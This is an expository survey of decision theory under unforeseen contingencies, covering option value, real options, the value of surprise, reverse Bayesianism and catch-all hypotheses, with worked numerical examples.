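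*Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) separates how likely each taste is from how much the agent would care about the options under it by letting the ranking of menus depend on outside information, such as the result of a botanical survey. If the survey changes the probabilities but not how much the agent would care, then changes in the ranking carry information about the probabilities. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) gives the exact condition under which those probabilities are unique. The method works only with outside events that someone can list.

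Another limitation is that Kreps's agent has a complete list of its options, even though it may not know what will make one attractive. If a botanist discovers that a plant on the site could be farmed elsewhere, the owner could have both the drug and the development, an action that was on none of her menus. A preference for flexibility among listed actions gives no value to finding new ones. Some computer scientists instead count the situations an agent can still reach, which avoids listing tastes but still requires describing those situations.

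It is also unclear whether the contingencies in these models are really unforeseen. The agent behaves as if it knew every way its payoffs could turn out, but not the events that would produce them. Dekel and colleagues (2001) are agnostic about whether it actually foresees these payoffs. In *A Model of Limited Foresight*, Kochov (2010) proves that a large class of models, those that value a current choice by working back from the choices that will follow, imply perfect foresight. The calculation that gave 19 for the site works this way. In Kochov's own model, the set of events the agent foresees can grow over time.

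An observer can detect a real failure of foresight by comparing an agent's choices among menus with its later choices from them, as Ahn and Sarver do in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*. If the agent saw no value in having salad on the menu but later often picks salad when it is available, it failed to foresee that it would sometimes want salad. Ahn and Sarver give conditions for this kind of oversight and for the agent anticipating its later choices correctly. This comparison requires the later choices, so it can't help the agent when it first has to decide which options to keep open.

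### When only acting reveals anything

The site example favours waiting partly because the agent learns while it waits. In Traeger's model, the agent learns the uncertain value between the two periods, whatever it does. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the agent's ignorance. In that case, the agent should develop the site at once.

An agent often has to act to learn, and an irreversible action may then be right even if it looks worse than doing nothing. Suppose an agent owns two similar plots of land. Leaving a plot alone is worth 12. Developing it is worth 30 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 9. Both plots would have the same outcome, which the agent can learn only by developing one. Leaving both alone is worth 24, and developing both at once is worth 18. If the agent develops one first, it earns 9 on average and can then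 develop the other only if the first succeeded, so the second plot is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 12 = 17.4. The total is 26.4, so the agent should develop one plot first.

Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, delay avoids spending that would be unrecoverable if warming proved less serious than expected, but it also allows irreversible warming. An agent that wants to keep its options open therefore has to compare the options it would lose by acting with those it would lose by waiting.

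A defender of option value can accept all this, because the calculation still works if the agent counts what each action would reveal, as in the example of the two plots. This is an objection only to the simple rule of waiting whenever the agent is uncertain and the action is irreversible. The agent may also be able to do better than either extreme by developing only part of a plot. If developing a tenth of one plot revealed as much as developing all of it, the total would rise from 26.4 to about 34.

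The reply is weaker when the important outcomes are missing from the model. The agent then can't compare what it would discover by waiting and by acting, and a general preference for flexibility doesn't determine which it should do. Waiting protects the options the agent already has, but it may be able to find others only by acting. Small trials aren't always a safe compromise. For example, the conservationist's moths could breed and spread after even a small release.

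### When nobody can say what failure would look like

Businesses use the same reasoning, which they call real options. A firm makes a small investment, learns from it, and then either invests heavily or abandons the project. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that this reasoning fails when the firm discovers new possibilities as it goes along.

Financial options are easy to value because the holder of an option on a share can't change the share's value, and the market price shows everyone what the share is worth. The holder can "wait and see". A firm developing a new technology has to "act and see", because its own work changes both the project and its value. If a product fails with its intended customers, the firm can try other customers, another design or another year of research.

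Adner and Levinthal compare this to Karl Popper's view that tests can prove a scientific hypothesis false but never prove it true. For a business project, the asymmetry is reversed. A firm can prove that a technology works in some market, but it can't prove that the technology would fail in every market and with every refinement, so no result forces the firm to stop.

The value of a real option depends on stopping when the prospects turn out to be poor. Suppose a firm can spend 2 on a trial that succeeds with probability 0.2. After a success, it can spend another 8 on a product worth 20. After a failure, the planned product is worth nothing. If the firm always stops after a failure, the project is worth 0.2 × 12 − 2 = 0.4. If it instead spends the 8 after a failure with probability q, the project is worth 0.4 − 6.4q, which falls to zero when q is 1/16.

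Adner and Levinthal give several reasons to expect that chance to be high. Most projects have no expiry date. Executives who oversee many projects can drop one easily, but the managers running it may stake their careers on it. Staff at one high-technology company used the term "death row" for projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

The firm could set strict milestones and deadlines at the start. Adner and Levinthal accept that this makes real-options reasoning workable, but argue that the firm would lose discoveries it didn't plan for. In the example, continuing after a failed trial would be worthwhile if the unplanned uses the team found were worth more than 8 on average. If nobody can describe those uses in advance, the firm can't calculate that average, so it can't tell whether its deadline is preventing waste or cutting off the best part of the project.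 Adner and Levinthal conclude that real-options methods are better suited to investments with a narrow range of outcomes, such as a foreign factory or a technology licence, than to open-ended research.

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a reply in the same journal issue, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow argue that criteria fixed at the start ignore what the firm will learn. They imagine a firm that sends a ship up an uncharted river to look for gold. The crew finds the gold much nearer the coast than expected, so the best way to reach it is by railway instead of by boat. If the firm had judged the expedition only by its original plan, it might have missed this. For McGrath and colleagues, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the firm better access to them than its rivals have, and a firm can invest for the sake of the knowledge it will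 gain.

They also argue that firms have other ways to stop projects, such as announcing a spending limit or having someone who didn't start the project evaluate it. McGrath advised a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. The team switched to small initial markets where customers would pay to have an existing problem solved. The company later moved the work into another business unit and closed the venture, which was easier because it had committed less. This is a single case, told by the team's adviser, but it shows how a firm can limit its losses without knowing in advance what it will find.

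Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) make a similar defence in *Real options pricing and organizations*. They expect organisations to invent rules of thumb that preserve the basic insight of option pricing and counter the biases of the people who apply it. Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, objecting that their critics treat the difficulty as one of implementation. They argue that an investment that gives access to a known set of later investments raises different problems from an experiment that leads to new ones.

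McGrath and colleagues are right that an open-ended project can have option value, but their definition doesn't give the firm a way to calculate it. The Bluetooth team limited its losses by spending less, not by estimating the value of what it might find. Adner and Levinthal instead propose slack search, an idea from earlier work on organisations. The organisation sets aside modest resources, lets people explore without approval for each project, and examines a project closely only when it needs substantial funding. It sets the amount by custom or rule of thumb rather than by calculation. McGrath and colleagues object that slack search gives managers no way to distinguish sensible persistence from continued spending on a failing project.

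## Giving the unknown outcome a probability and a value

Some economists have tried to calculate the value of exploration by adding the unknown outcome to the model with its own probability and utility. The agent can't describe the outcome, but it may have a view about how likely such an outcome is and whether it would be welcome. An organisation that sets its exploration budget by custom doesn't have to make either estimate.

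### A placeholder for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, start with a list of actions and a list of known consequences. They add one more consequence, x, which means "none of the above". It stands for whatever the agent hasn't thought of, which might be one thing, many things or nothing. A state of the world specifies the consequence of each action, and that consequence can be x.

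In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines for the same condition. The known results are success and failure, judged for example by whether her cholesterol falls below a target. Either medicine might also have a long-term side effect that nobody has foreseen. With three possible consequences for each medicine, there are nine states.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ | s₉ |
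|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | success | failure | success | failure | x | x | success | failure | x |
| New medicine | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | x | x | x |

The patient can fully describe the first four states. Without x, these would be her whole model, and she would be certain that one of them was true. Each of the other five states has at least one gap.

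Karni and Vierø want to infer the patient's probabilities and utilities from her choices among bets, so they allow only bets that someone could settle. A bet can pay a known consequence in any state. It can pay x only in s₅ to s₉, where something new appears and a bookmaker could promise in advance to deliver it, whatever it turned out to be. A bet that paid x in s₁ would be meaningless, because nothing new appears there. This is also why Karni and Vierø don't add x to the outcomes in Savage's theory. If they did, the patient would have to rank acts that yield x in every state, including those where nothing new appears.

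Suppose her choices among the permitted bets meet conditions of coherence much like Savage's. Suppose also that her ranking of x against the known consequences doesn't depend on what a bet pays in the first four states. Karni and Vierø prove that she then ranks acts by

EU(f) = Σ π(s) · u(f(s)) over s₁ to s₄ + Σ π(s) · u\*(f(s)) over s₅ to s₉

where f(s) is what act f yields in state s, π(s) is the probability of that state, and u is the utility of known consequences. The function u\* agrees with u on everything known and adds a single new number, u\*(x), the utility of the unknown.

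The agent's choices reveal both the probability she gives to something new appearing and the utility she gives to it. If she is indifferent between a bet that pays a prize when nothing new appears and a lottery with a 90 percent chance of the same prize, she thinks something new has a 10 percent chance of appearing. To find its utility, let success be worth 10 and failure 0, and consider only the states where something new appears. If she is indifferent between receiving the new thing and having a 70 percent chance of success, then its utility, u\*(x), is 7. The utility can also lie outside the range of the known consequences. It is 40 if she is indifferent between certain success and a lottery with a 25 percent chance of the new thing and a 75 percent chance of failure. It is −90 if she is indifferent between certain failure and a lottery with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent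 chance of the new thing.

### Fear, excitement or a forecast

Now suppose doctors have used the old medicine for so long that the patient rules out any surprise from it. This eliminates s₅, s₆ and s₉. She assigns probability 0.4 to s₁, 0.2 to s₂, 0.1 to s₃, 0.2 to s₄, 0.06 to s₇ and 0.04 to s₈. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.56, so it is worth 5.6. The new one succeeds with probability 0.6 and surprises her with probability 0.1, so it is worth 6 + 0.1 · u\*(x). She should take the new medicine if u\*(x) is above −4.

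A patient whose u\*(x) is −20 will take the old medicine, even though she would bet that the new one is more likely to succeed. Karni and Vierø treat this combination of choices as evidence that someone is aware of her own unawareness. If she considered only the first four states, she would take the medicine she would bet on.

They interpret a high u\*(x) as excitement about the unknown and a low one as fear of it. But either value could instead reflect a calm forecast. A patient may have a low u\*(x) because she has noticed that unforeseen side effects are usually unpleasant, and the theorem provides no way to distinguish this forecast from fear.

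Karni and Vierø place no limits on how good or bad the unknown might be. They contrast this with a 2015 model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, which has two unforeseen consequences, one better than everything known and one worse. An agent in that model prefers any action it thinks could bring a good surprise over any action it thinks could bring no surprises. No known drawback could then be large enough to deter it. With a single utility and a probability for each state, the agent can instead weigh the chance of a surprise against what it gives up.

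### Surprise in a repeated choice

Halpern and colleagues extend this idea to the repeated choices that their tribe and governor faced. They add two quantities to the agent's calculation. One is ξ(a), the discovery probability, which is the chance that action a will produce something that none of the agent's current models can explain. The other is v\*, the value of surprise. It is the agent's best guess at the total discounted value of a discovery that makes it abandon its current beliefs. The value of an action becomes

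V\*(a) = ξ(a) · v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) · V(a)

where V(a) is the ordinary value of the action if no surprise occurs: its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of facing the problem again. The agent revises ξ as observations come in, and its later choices take the revised chances of surprise into account.

The value of surprise includes both the utility of an unfamiliar consequence and the value of what the agent can do with its new knowledge. When the cobra bounty failed, the governor got −5 but could then withdraw the bounty and get −2 in each later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, this surprise was worth −5 − 18 = −23, whereas never paying the bounty would have been worth −20.

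In a one-period version of the earlier example, the familiar action pays 10 and can't surprise the agent. The novel action has an ordinary value of 8, so it is the better choice if

ξ · v\* + (1 − ξ) · 8 > 10, or equivalently v\* > 8 + 2/ξ

If the chance of surprise is 0.1, v\* must exceed 28, and if it is 0.01, v\* must exceed 208. The agent gives up 2 in ordinary value by taking the novel action, and the surprise has to make up for this in the few cases where it happens.

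Halpern and colleagues expect novelty to affect the choice only when the known options are poor, which is true for a given v\*. If the familiar action paid 100 instead of 10, v\* would have to exceed 928 at a discovery probability of 0.1 for exploration to be worthwhile. But a large enough v\* would outweigh any known payoff.

The formula also implies that a general sense of ignorance is no reason to explore. If the familiar action had the same 0.1 chance of surprise, v\* would add the same amount to both actions, and the agent would take the familiar one however large v\* was. The agent has a reason to explore only if it thinks some actions are more likely to surprise it than others.

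### The ritual again

The tribe gets 9 a day from its ritual, so with a discount factor of 0.9, performing it forever is worth 90. Skipping it once and resuming the next day, with no surprise, is worth 81. (A footnote in Halpern and colleagues' paper values skipping at 0, but that would be right only if the tribe never resumed. Their own definition gives 81.)

Suppose the ritual itself can't surprise anyone, and a failed test, a morning on which the sun stays down as predicted, ends all expectation of surprise. Skipping once is then worthwhile only if

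ξ · v\* + (1 − ξ) · 81 > 90, or equivalently v\* > 81 + 9/ξ

v\* must exceed 171 if the discovery probability is 0.1, and 981 if it is 0.01. These totals are easier to judge as daily payoffs. At this discount factor, getting 17.1 every day forever is worth 171, and getting 98.1 every day forever is worth 981.

The true discovery would be worth much less than either. The tribe would learn that it could have the sunrise, worth 10 a day, without the ritual, for a total of 100. If it set v\* at 100, it would skip the ritual only if ξ was above 9/19, or about 47 percent. The earlier formula for a tribe that had the true model in mind gives the same threshold at this discount factor. So v\* replaces a model that the tribe can't write down, and whether the tribe decides correctly depends on how close its guess is to the value that model would have implied.

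The tribe's beliefs after a failed test also matter. If ξ stayed at its original level, the threshold for the first test would be the same, but a tribe that found one test worthwhile would find every later test worthwhile too. If the ritual really did make the sun rise, that tribe would keep testing forever and the sun would never rise again.

### Why tests may become less useful

Putting an unknown outcome in the model also changes how much the agent can learn from ordinary evidence. Madotto (2020), in *Essays on Unawareness in Economics*, studies an entrepreneur who knows only some of the possible outcomes of his project and gives the rest a single utility, as Karni and Vierø propose. He can delay the project to build a prototype or survey the market, then continue or return to paid work. Madotto finds that these tests are less valuable when the entrepreneur knows he is unaware of some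 outcomes, provided that his initial valuation of the project is correct.

In a small example, a project will pay 0, 10, 20 or 30, each with probability 1/4, and paid work is worth 12. A test gives a good or a bad result. The chance of a good result is 10 percent if the project will pay 0, 40 percent if 10, 60 percent if 20, and 90 percent if 30.

| | Expected payoff before the test | After a good result | After a bad result | Value of the test |
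|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur who knows all four payoffs | 15 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 1.75 |
| Entrepreneur who knows only 10 and 20 | 15 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 0 |

The less aware entrepreneur gives x its correct probability of one half and its correct average value of 15, and he knows that x produces good and bad results equally often. But because he has combined the 0 and the 30 into one item, he can't see that a bad result makes the 0 much more likely than the 30. After a bad result, the better-informed entrepreneur quits, but the less aware one continues because 14.5 is still more than 12, so the test is worthless to him. Madotto shows that, in general, being unaware of a more extreme outcome reduces the value of testing further, as long as combining the outcomes doesn't make good news look like bad news.

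Optimism or pessimism about the unknown can strengthen or offset this effect. In the example, the test is worth most, 0.25, to a pessimist who values x at 9, because he is undecided between the project and paid work. It is worth less to a more hopeful or gloomier entrepreneur, because he already leans towards one option and needs stronger evidence to switch.

Madotto suggests this may help explain why many people start businesses and persist with them despite low returns. In his account, they start because they are hopeful about the unknown, and bad results then don't lower their expectations enough to make them quit. He derives this from the model without testing it on data, and economists have other explanations, such as the pleasure of being one's own boss.

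The result is compatible with Halpern and colleagues' case for exploring. Madotto's tests never reveal what x contains, so he measures the value of learning more about a project whose unknown outcomes stay unknown until it is finished. An agent that accepted both models might reasonably do fewer market surveys and try more unfamiliar projects.

### A hypothetical prior

If the agent had probabilities for what it might discover, it could calculate the value of surprise instead of guessing it. *Learning and Discovery* (Jovanovic, 2009), a preliminary conference paper, obtains those probabilities from a hypothetical prior. The analyst lists every possible state, including those the agent hasn't thought of, and assigns a prior to the whole list. The agent's actual beliefs are this prior restricted to the states it is aware of and updated on the evidence. When the agent discovers a new state,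 the restricted prior expands to include it, and the agent re-evaluates all its past evidence.

For example, an agent is certain that a coin is fair and bets a dollar on heads each time. The coin always lands tails. After twelve tails, the agent realises that the coin might be unable to land heads, and gives this possibility the same prior probability as fairness. Its expected payoff per toss drops at once from 50 cents to less than a tenth of a cent. An agent that had given this possibility a tiny probability from the start would have changed its mind more gradually, mostly over about ten tosses. Jovanovic shows that a very informative signal could make the second agent's beliefs jump like the first agent's. He can therefore treat a discovery as a strong signal about a state with a very low prior probability, and standard theory can value such a signal.

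He then writes the value of the agent's beliefs b as

V(b) = maxₐ E[immediate payoff + δ · V(b′)]

where b′ is what the agent will believe next period, possibly after a discovery. The agent calculates the immediate payoff using only the states it is aware of, but the expectation of V(b′) includes the discoveries its action might lead to. It can therefore have a reason to pay for research even though the undiscovered states don't affect its estimate of today's payoff.

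In one of Jovanovic's applications, a firm can pay to discover new technologies. Suppose the output of a new technology is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each discovery costs 0.18, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the firm's best technology so far produces 0.8, a new one has a 20 percent chance of being better, and the average improvement would then be 0.1, so the expected improvement is 0.02 per period. Because the improvement would start next period and last forever, its present value is nine times that, or 0.18, which equals the cost of a discovery. The firm should therefore keep searching until it has a technology that produces at least 0.8.

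This gives a definite answer without describing any undiscovered technology. But the firm must know how good undiscovered technologies tend to be, and Jovanovic assumes at this point that its guess is correct. That may be reasonable for a laboratory that has tested hundreds of similar compounds, but the tribe has no comparable record of discoveries about the sunrise. Jovanovic also leaves open how the probability of each discovery depends on the agent's actions and beliefs. He suggests restrictions, such as letting agents think only of ideas close to their current ones, or counting a new idea as a discovery only if it fits the evidence well enough. He demonstrates the method in examples and notes that a general result is still missing.

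### Is the value of surprise arbitrary?

Without such a prior, v\* is only a guess. A high enough v\* makes any action with some chance of surprise worth taking, however small that chance is and however much reward the agent gives up by taking it. The agent can also justify never exploring by setting v\* low enough.

Lowering ξ after each failure doesn't remove the problem, because the agent's choice of v\* still determines when it eventually stops. Suppose the agent in the 10-against-8 example starts with ξ at 0.1, lowers it to 1/(n + 10) after n trials without a surprise, and uses the one-period formula each time. It will make 486 fruitless trials before giving up if v\* is 1,000, and 4,986 if v\* is 10,000.

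One reply is that the agent's preferences reveal v\*. A single decision to explore can't reveal it, because the decision doesn't separate the chance of a discovery from its value. The site owner's choices among menus have the same problem. Karni and Vierø's bets do separate the two. A bet that nothing new will appear reveals the probability, and a trade between x and the known consequences reveals the utility. Such trades could be hard to carry out, because someone would have to deliver an unforeseen side effect on demand.

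Madotto suggests inferring attitudes from behaviour instead. In his model, entrepreneurs who are more hopeful about the unknown start earlier. If most entrepreneurs are fearful, the early starters should take longer to finish their projects, because they are willing to wait longer for a good result. If most are confident, the early starters should finish sooner, because they see less need to test. In both cases, they should be less likely to give up. If early starters give up more often, Madotto would conclude that they are in business because they enjoy it.

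Once choices have revealed v\*, the agent has to use it consistently. Suppose it takes the novel action when the chance of surprise is 0.01, which implies a v\* of at least 208. It should then prefer a second action, with the same ordinary value of 8 but a 0.1 chance of surprise, to a sure payoff of 27. Choosing the sure payoff would contradict its earlier choice. The agent could answer that the second action would lead to a less valuable kind of surprise, but then it needs a different v\* for each action, and the formula constrains its choices much less.

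Consistency still doesn't show that 208 is a sensible number. Expected utility theory doesn't determine how much anyone should value a payoff of 20 either, and nobody calls the theory empty for that reason. But an agent can think about what a familiar outcome would be like and revise its valuation. It has less to go on with an unknown outcome, because it can't examine it like this.

An agent that has been surprised before can use the value of those surprises to help set v\*, and it needs a special reason to set v\* far above their average. Halpern and colleagues provide for updating ξ but not v\*, so the agent would need an additional rule to learn v\* from experience. It would also have to notice its surprises. In another chapter, Madotto shows that discovering one beneficial effect can make a researcher less able to recognise others, because good results no longer look unusual enough to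 need a new explanation.

The average of past surprises is a poor guide if a few surprises matter far more than the rest. Madotto mentions that patent lawyers at Bell Labs were at first unwilling to apply for a patent on the laser, because light waves had never mattered to telephones. He also mentions thalidomide, a sedative whose unforeseen effects on pregnancy left more than 10,000 infants with severe malformations. Suppose that one surprise in a thousand is worth 200,000 and the others are worth 8. The true average is about 208, but an agent that has had a hundred surprises has a 90 percent chance of having seen only 8s. In that case, it would estimate v\* at 8 and stop exploring.

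Experience also corrects a v\* that is too high more reliably than one that is too low, just as it corrected the governor's mistake about the bounty but not the tribe's mistake about the ritual.

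## Planning for beliefs the agent does not yet have

The value of surprise includes what the agent can do with a discovery. This part is hard to calculate because the agent's next choice will depend on its beliefs at that point, which the discovery will have changed.

Ordinary planning deals with changing beliefs by listing the possible future beliefs in advance. As in the opening example, the agent picks the best action for each possible result and averages over the results. If the novel action might also do something the agent can't describe, the plan needs another branch, and the agent doesn't know what it would believe or want at the end of it.

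Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, studies an agent that expects to make discoveries over many periods. She compares its future to a tree that can sprout new branches in many places, and argues that the agent can't plan for every branch in a way that will still be best when it gets there. The agent instead estimates its future utility from what it is aware of now. After a discovery, it may abandon its plan while still thinking the plan was right given what it knew. Before a discovery, it can't tell undiscovered consequences apart, so its plan can't include different instructions for an unforeseen cure and an unforeseen poison.

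The agent could plan better if it knew how a discovery would affect its existing beliefs, even without knowing what the discovery would be.

### Keeping the old ratios

When an agent conditions on evidence, it rules out some possibilities and scales up the rest, keeping the ratios between them. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that an agent should do the opposite when it discovers new possibilities. It should scale down the old ones to make room and again keep the ratios between them:

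π(s) / π(s′) = π\*(s) / π\*(s′)

Here π and π\* are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and s and s′ are any two states it already thought possible. If the agent later ruled out all the new states by conditioning, it would get its old probabilities back.

Suppose a patient choosing between an old and a new medicine has considered only success and failure. She then learns that the new medicine might cause a side effect, which she thinks would be as bad as failure. The table shows two possible responses that follow the rule. Success is worth 10, and failure and the side effect are each worth 0.

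| | Before | After, if the side effect gets 0.05 | After, if the side effect gets 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both medicines succeed | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Only the new one succeeds | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.24 |
| Only the old one succeeds | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Both fail | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.08 |
| New one has the side effect, old one succeeds | – | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| New one has the side effect, old one fails | – | 0.02 | 0.08 |
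| Expected utility of the new medicine | 7 | 6.65 | 5.6 |
| Expected utility of the old medicine | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first four probabilities stay in the ratio 4:3:2:1 in both cases, but the patient should take the new medicine in one and the old medicine in the other. Karni and Vierø accept that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new events. They reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't predict an agent's starting probabilities either. That is a fair comparison, but an agent needs the probability of the new events to decide whether to explore.

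They derive the rule from a condition on preferences. If two acts would have the same results in every new state, the discovery should not change which of them the agent prefers. They also assume that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries over the consequences it already knew.

The rule works slightly differently when the agent discovers a new action. If a third medicine becomes available, each old state splits into one where the medicine succeeds and one where it fails, and their probabilities add up to that of the old state. The rule also covers connections that the agent had thought impossible. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. If a doctor had assigned zero probability to a link between the bowls and the fever, conditioning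 could never have raised it, but reverse Bayesianism allows a positive probability once he learns of the link.

If this rule always held, an agent would know before exploring that no discovery would change its relative confidence in the possibilities it already had in mind.

### When the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. Your odds on an affair against a friendship might reasonably fall from 4:1 to 1:2, but reverse Bayesianism would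 keep them at 4:1.

As another example, nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether the measured speed of light would depend on the observer's speed, but they hadn't thought of special relativity. When Einstein proposed it, their relative confidence in the answers changed.

The rule can also fail when the agent only divides its old possibilities more finely. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone going to a cinema to see a film that could be in French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. She thinks the owner prefers simple films, and she associates simple language with thrillers. Suppose she initially thought the two genres equally likely, and now gives simple language a probability of 0.8. If she gives a thriller a probability of 0.7 when the language is simple and 0.3 when it is difficult,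 her overall probability for a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

A defender of the rule could say that "the film is a thriller" changes meaning once the agent has thought about language, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and the rule would then give little guidance on how anyone should change their mind. They accept that the ratios should stay the same if the discovery is irrelevant to the possibilities in question. For example, a tenant who realises that her landlord might sell the flat shouldn't change her odds on having noisy neighbours. But an agent that hasn't yet made a discovery may not know what it will be relevant to.

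Anna Mahtani also rejects the rule. She argues that whether it holds depends on how one represents the growth in awareness, as reported in de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024). To see how this could matter, suppose a farmer finds a chewed cactus and thinks that a moth and a beetle are equally likely culprits. She knows of only one local species of moth, so "a moth did it" and "that species did it" are the same possibility for her. Then she learns of a second species and gives it some probability. If she keeps the odds on a moth against a beetle even, the odds on the first species against a beetle must fall. If she instead keeps the odds on the first species against a beetle even, the odds on a moth against a beetle must rise. She can't preserve both ratios, and which one the rule preserves depends on which description of the old possibility she uses.

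*A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) agrees that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but argues that it can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs. The exceptions matter a great deal for exploration. Relativity was valuable partly because it changed what physicists thought of ideas they already had, and an agent that planned by reverse Bayesianism would leave this kind of benefit out of its estimate of the value of exploring.

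### The dispute over a catch-all

An agent can reserve probability for theories it has not yet thought of by including a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of its explicit hypotheses is true. Without one, the explicit hypotheses take up all the probability. Romanovskiy points out that a new theory would then have to start with probability zero, and that conditioning would keep it there whatever the evidence.

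De Canson traces the main objection to the philosopher Wesley Salmon. To update on evidence, an agent needs its likelihood under each hypothesis, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Nobody seems able to say how probable it would be if the truth were something nobody has thought of. Suppose theory A has probability 0.5, theory B has 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.2. An experiment produces a result with a likelihood of 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B. If L is its likelihood under the catch-all, the new probability of A is

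P(A | result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.03 + 0.2L)

The probability of A is 91 percent if L is 0 and 57 percent if L is 1. The probability of the catch-all, which an agent would want to know when deciding whether to look for a new theory, could be anything from 0 to 38 percent. The odds on A against B are 10 to 1 whatever L is. One response, from Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, is therefore to compare the explicit theories with each other and either give the catch-all an indefinite probability or not assign it one. Romanovskiy favours their approach.

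De Canson replies that an agent can know useful things about a hypothesis without knowing what it contains. In her example, someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two possibilities, a novel or poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else. A physicist who knows how many theories earlier physicists abandoned might be confident that nobody has formulated the true theory yet. Explicit hypotheses can be harder to judge than the catch-all. For example, the recipient may have no idea whether this friend is more likely to give a novel or poetry.

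De Canson also argues that the standard theory requires a catch-all anyway. If the recipient has a probability for "a novel or poetry", she must also have one for its negation, "something else", which may well be true. When the recipient first hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". If it had a probability of 0.5, the parts might get 0.2 and 0.3. On de Canson's view, awareness growth always refines what the agent already represented, because the agent learns to distinguish possibilities it had previously lumped together. This doesn't rescue reverse Bayesianism, though, since the film example is also a refinement.

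Steele and Stefánsson would leave the catch-all, "all the other ways the world might be", out of a general model. To understand it, an agent would need to grasp the whole set of possibilities, including the ones she can't articulate, and they doubt that this makes sense. An observer could add the catch-all, but the model would no longer describe the agent's point of view. An agent who doesn't suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete also doesn't reason with a catch-all.

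They do allow a narrower version, a subjective catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent suspects it may have left out and could later describe. An agent that explores in the hope of an unforeseen discovery already has this suspicion, so the two sides disagree less about exploration than about unawareness in general. But de Canson's examples work because the recipient knows her friend's taste and the physicist knows the history of physics. An agent without such background knowledge still has no obvious way to choose the likelihood.

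### A decision table with a gap

Steele and Stefánsson use the subjective catch-all in a model of planning. Their main example is a policymaker considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to counter climate change, and she expects side effects that she can't yet describe.

Her decision table has a column for each event she can list and one more, marked "??", for the catch-all. The listed events are also coarse, since "severe smog" may turn out to cover several different situations. The version below uses invented numbers to show how much better or worse going ahead would be than refraining.

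| | Cooling without smog (probability 0.6) | Cooling with severe smog (0.3) | ?? (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from going ahead | 10 | 2 | g |

The listed events contribute 6 + 0.6 = 6.6 to the expected gain, so she should go ahead if g is above −66. She could therefore prefer going ahead in every case she can describe and still reasonably refrain. If she refrains with these probabilities, her choice implies that she thinks g is no higher than −66. She might base this judgment on how earlier technologies turned out.

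The same method can work within a listed event. If the policymaker can describe "smog but otherwise no change", she can compare her preference in that case with her preference given smog in general. The difference shows how much she fears the kinds of smog she can't describe. This won't work if she suspects that every listed event includes something relevant she can't describe, because she then has no fully described case to compare against.

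### Expecting to change one's mind

The table assigns a value to the unknown but leaves out what the agent would gain by becoming aware of it before choosing. To account for this gain, Steele and Stefánsson propose a rule called Awareness Reflection. If an agent expects nothing to happen to it except that it becomes more aware, its present probability for each possibility should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The rule is similar to the condition of trust that Skyrms used to extend Good's theorem.

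They argue for this rule with bets. Suppose an agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.4 but is certain that it will lower this to 0.3 when it becomes more aware. It would pay 0.40 now for a ticket that pays 1 if the day is sunny, and later sell the ticket for 0.30, losing 0.10 whatever the weather. The rule doesn't apply if the agent expects to be on mind-altering drugs or to have an experience that transforms its outlook, since it then has less reason to trust its future beliefs.

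In their example, you are choosing between the beach and staying at home. You assign probability 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather you haven't thought of. You expect that when you work out what the missing weather is, your probabilities for sunshine and cloud will become either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal chances. The averages are still 0.4 each, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because you now think sunshine and cloud equally likely and will later think one three times as likely as the other.

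Adding payoffs to this example shows what you can calculate in advance. Suppose the beach is worth 10 in sunshine, 0 in cloud and 5 in the missing weather, and home is worth 6 whatever the weather. On your present beliefs, the beach is worth 5, so staying at home is better. If you could find out what the missing weather was before choosing, the beach would be worth 7 if your probability for sunshine rose to 0.6 and 3 if it fell to 0.2. You would go in the first case and stay at home in the second, for an average of 6.5. Becoming more aware is therefore worth 0.5, although you can't say what you would become aware of. If you planned by reverse Bayesianism and kept the same payoffs, you would expect your probabilities to stay the same and would value the discovery at 0.

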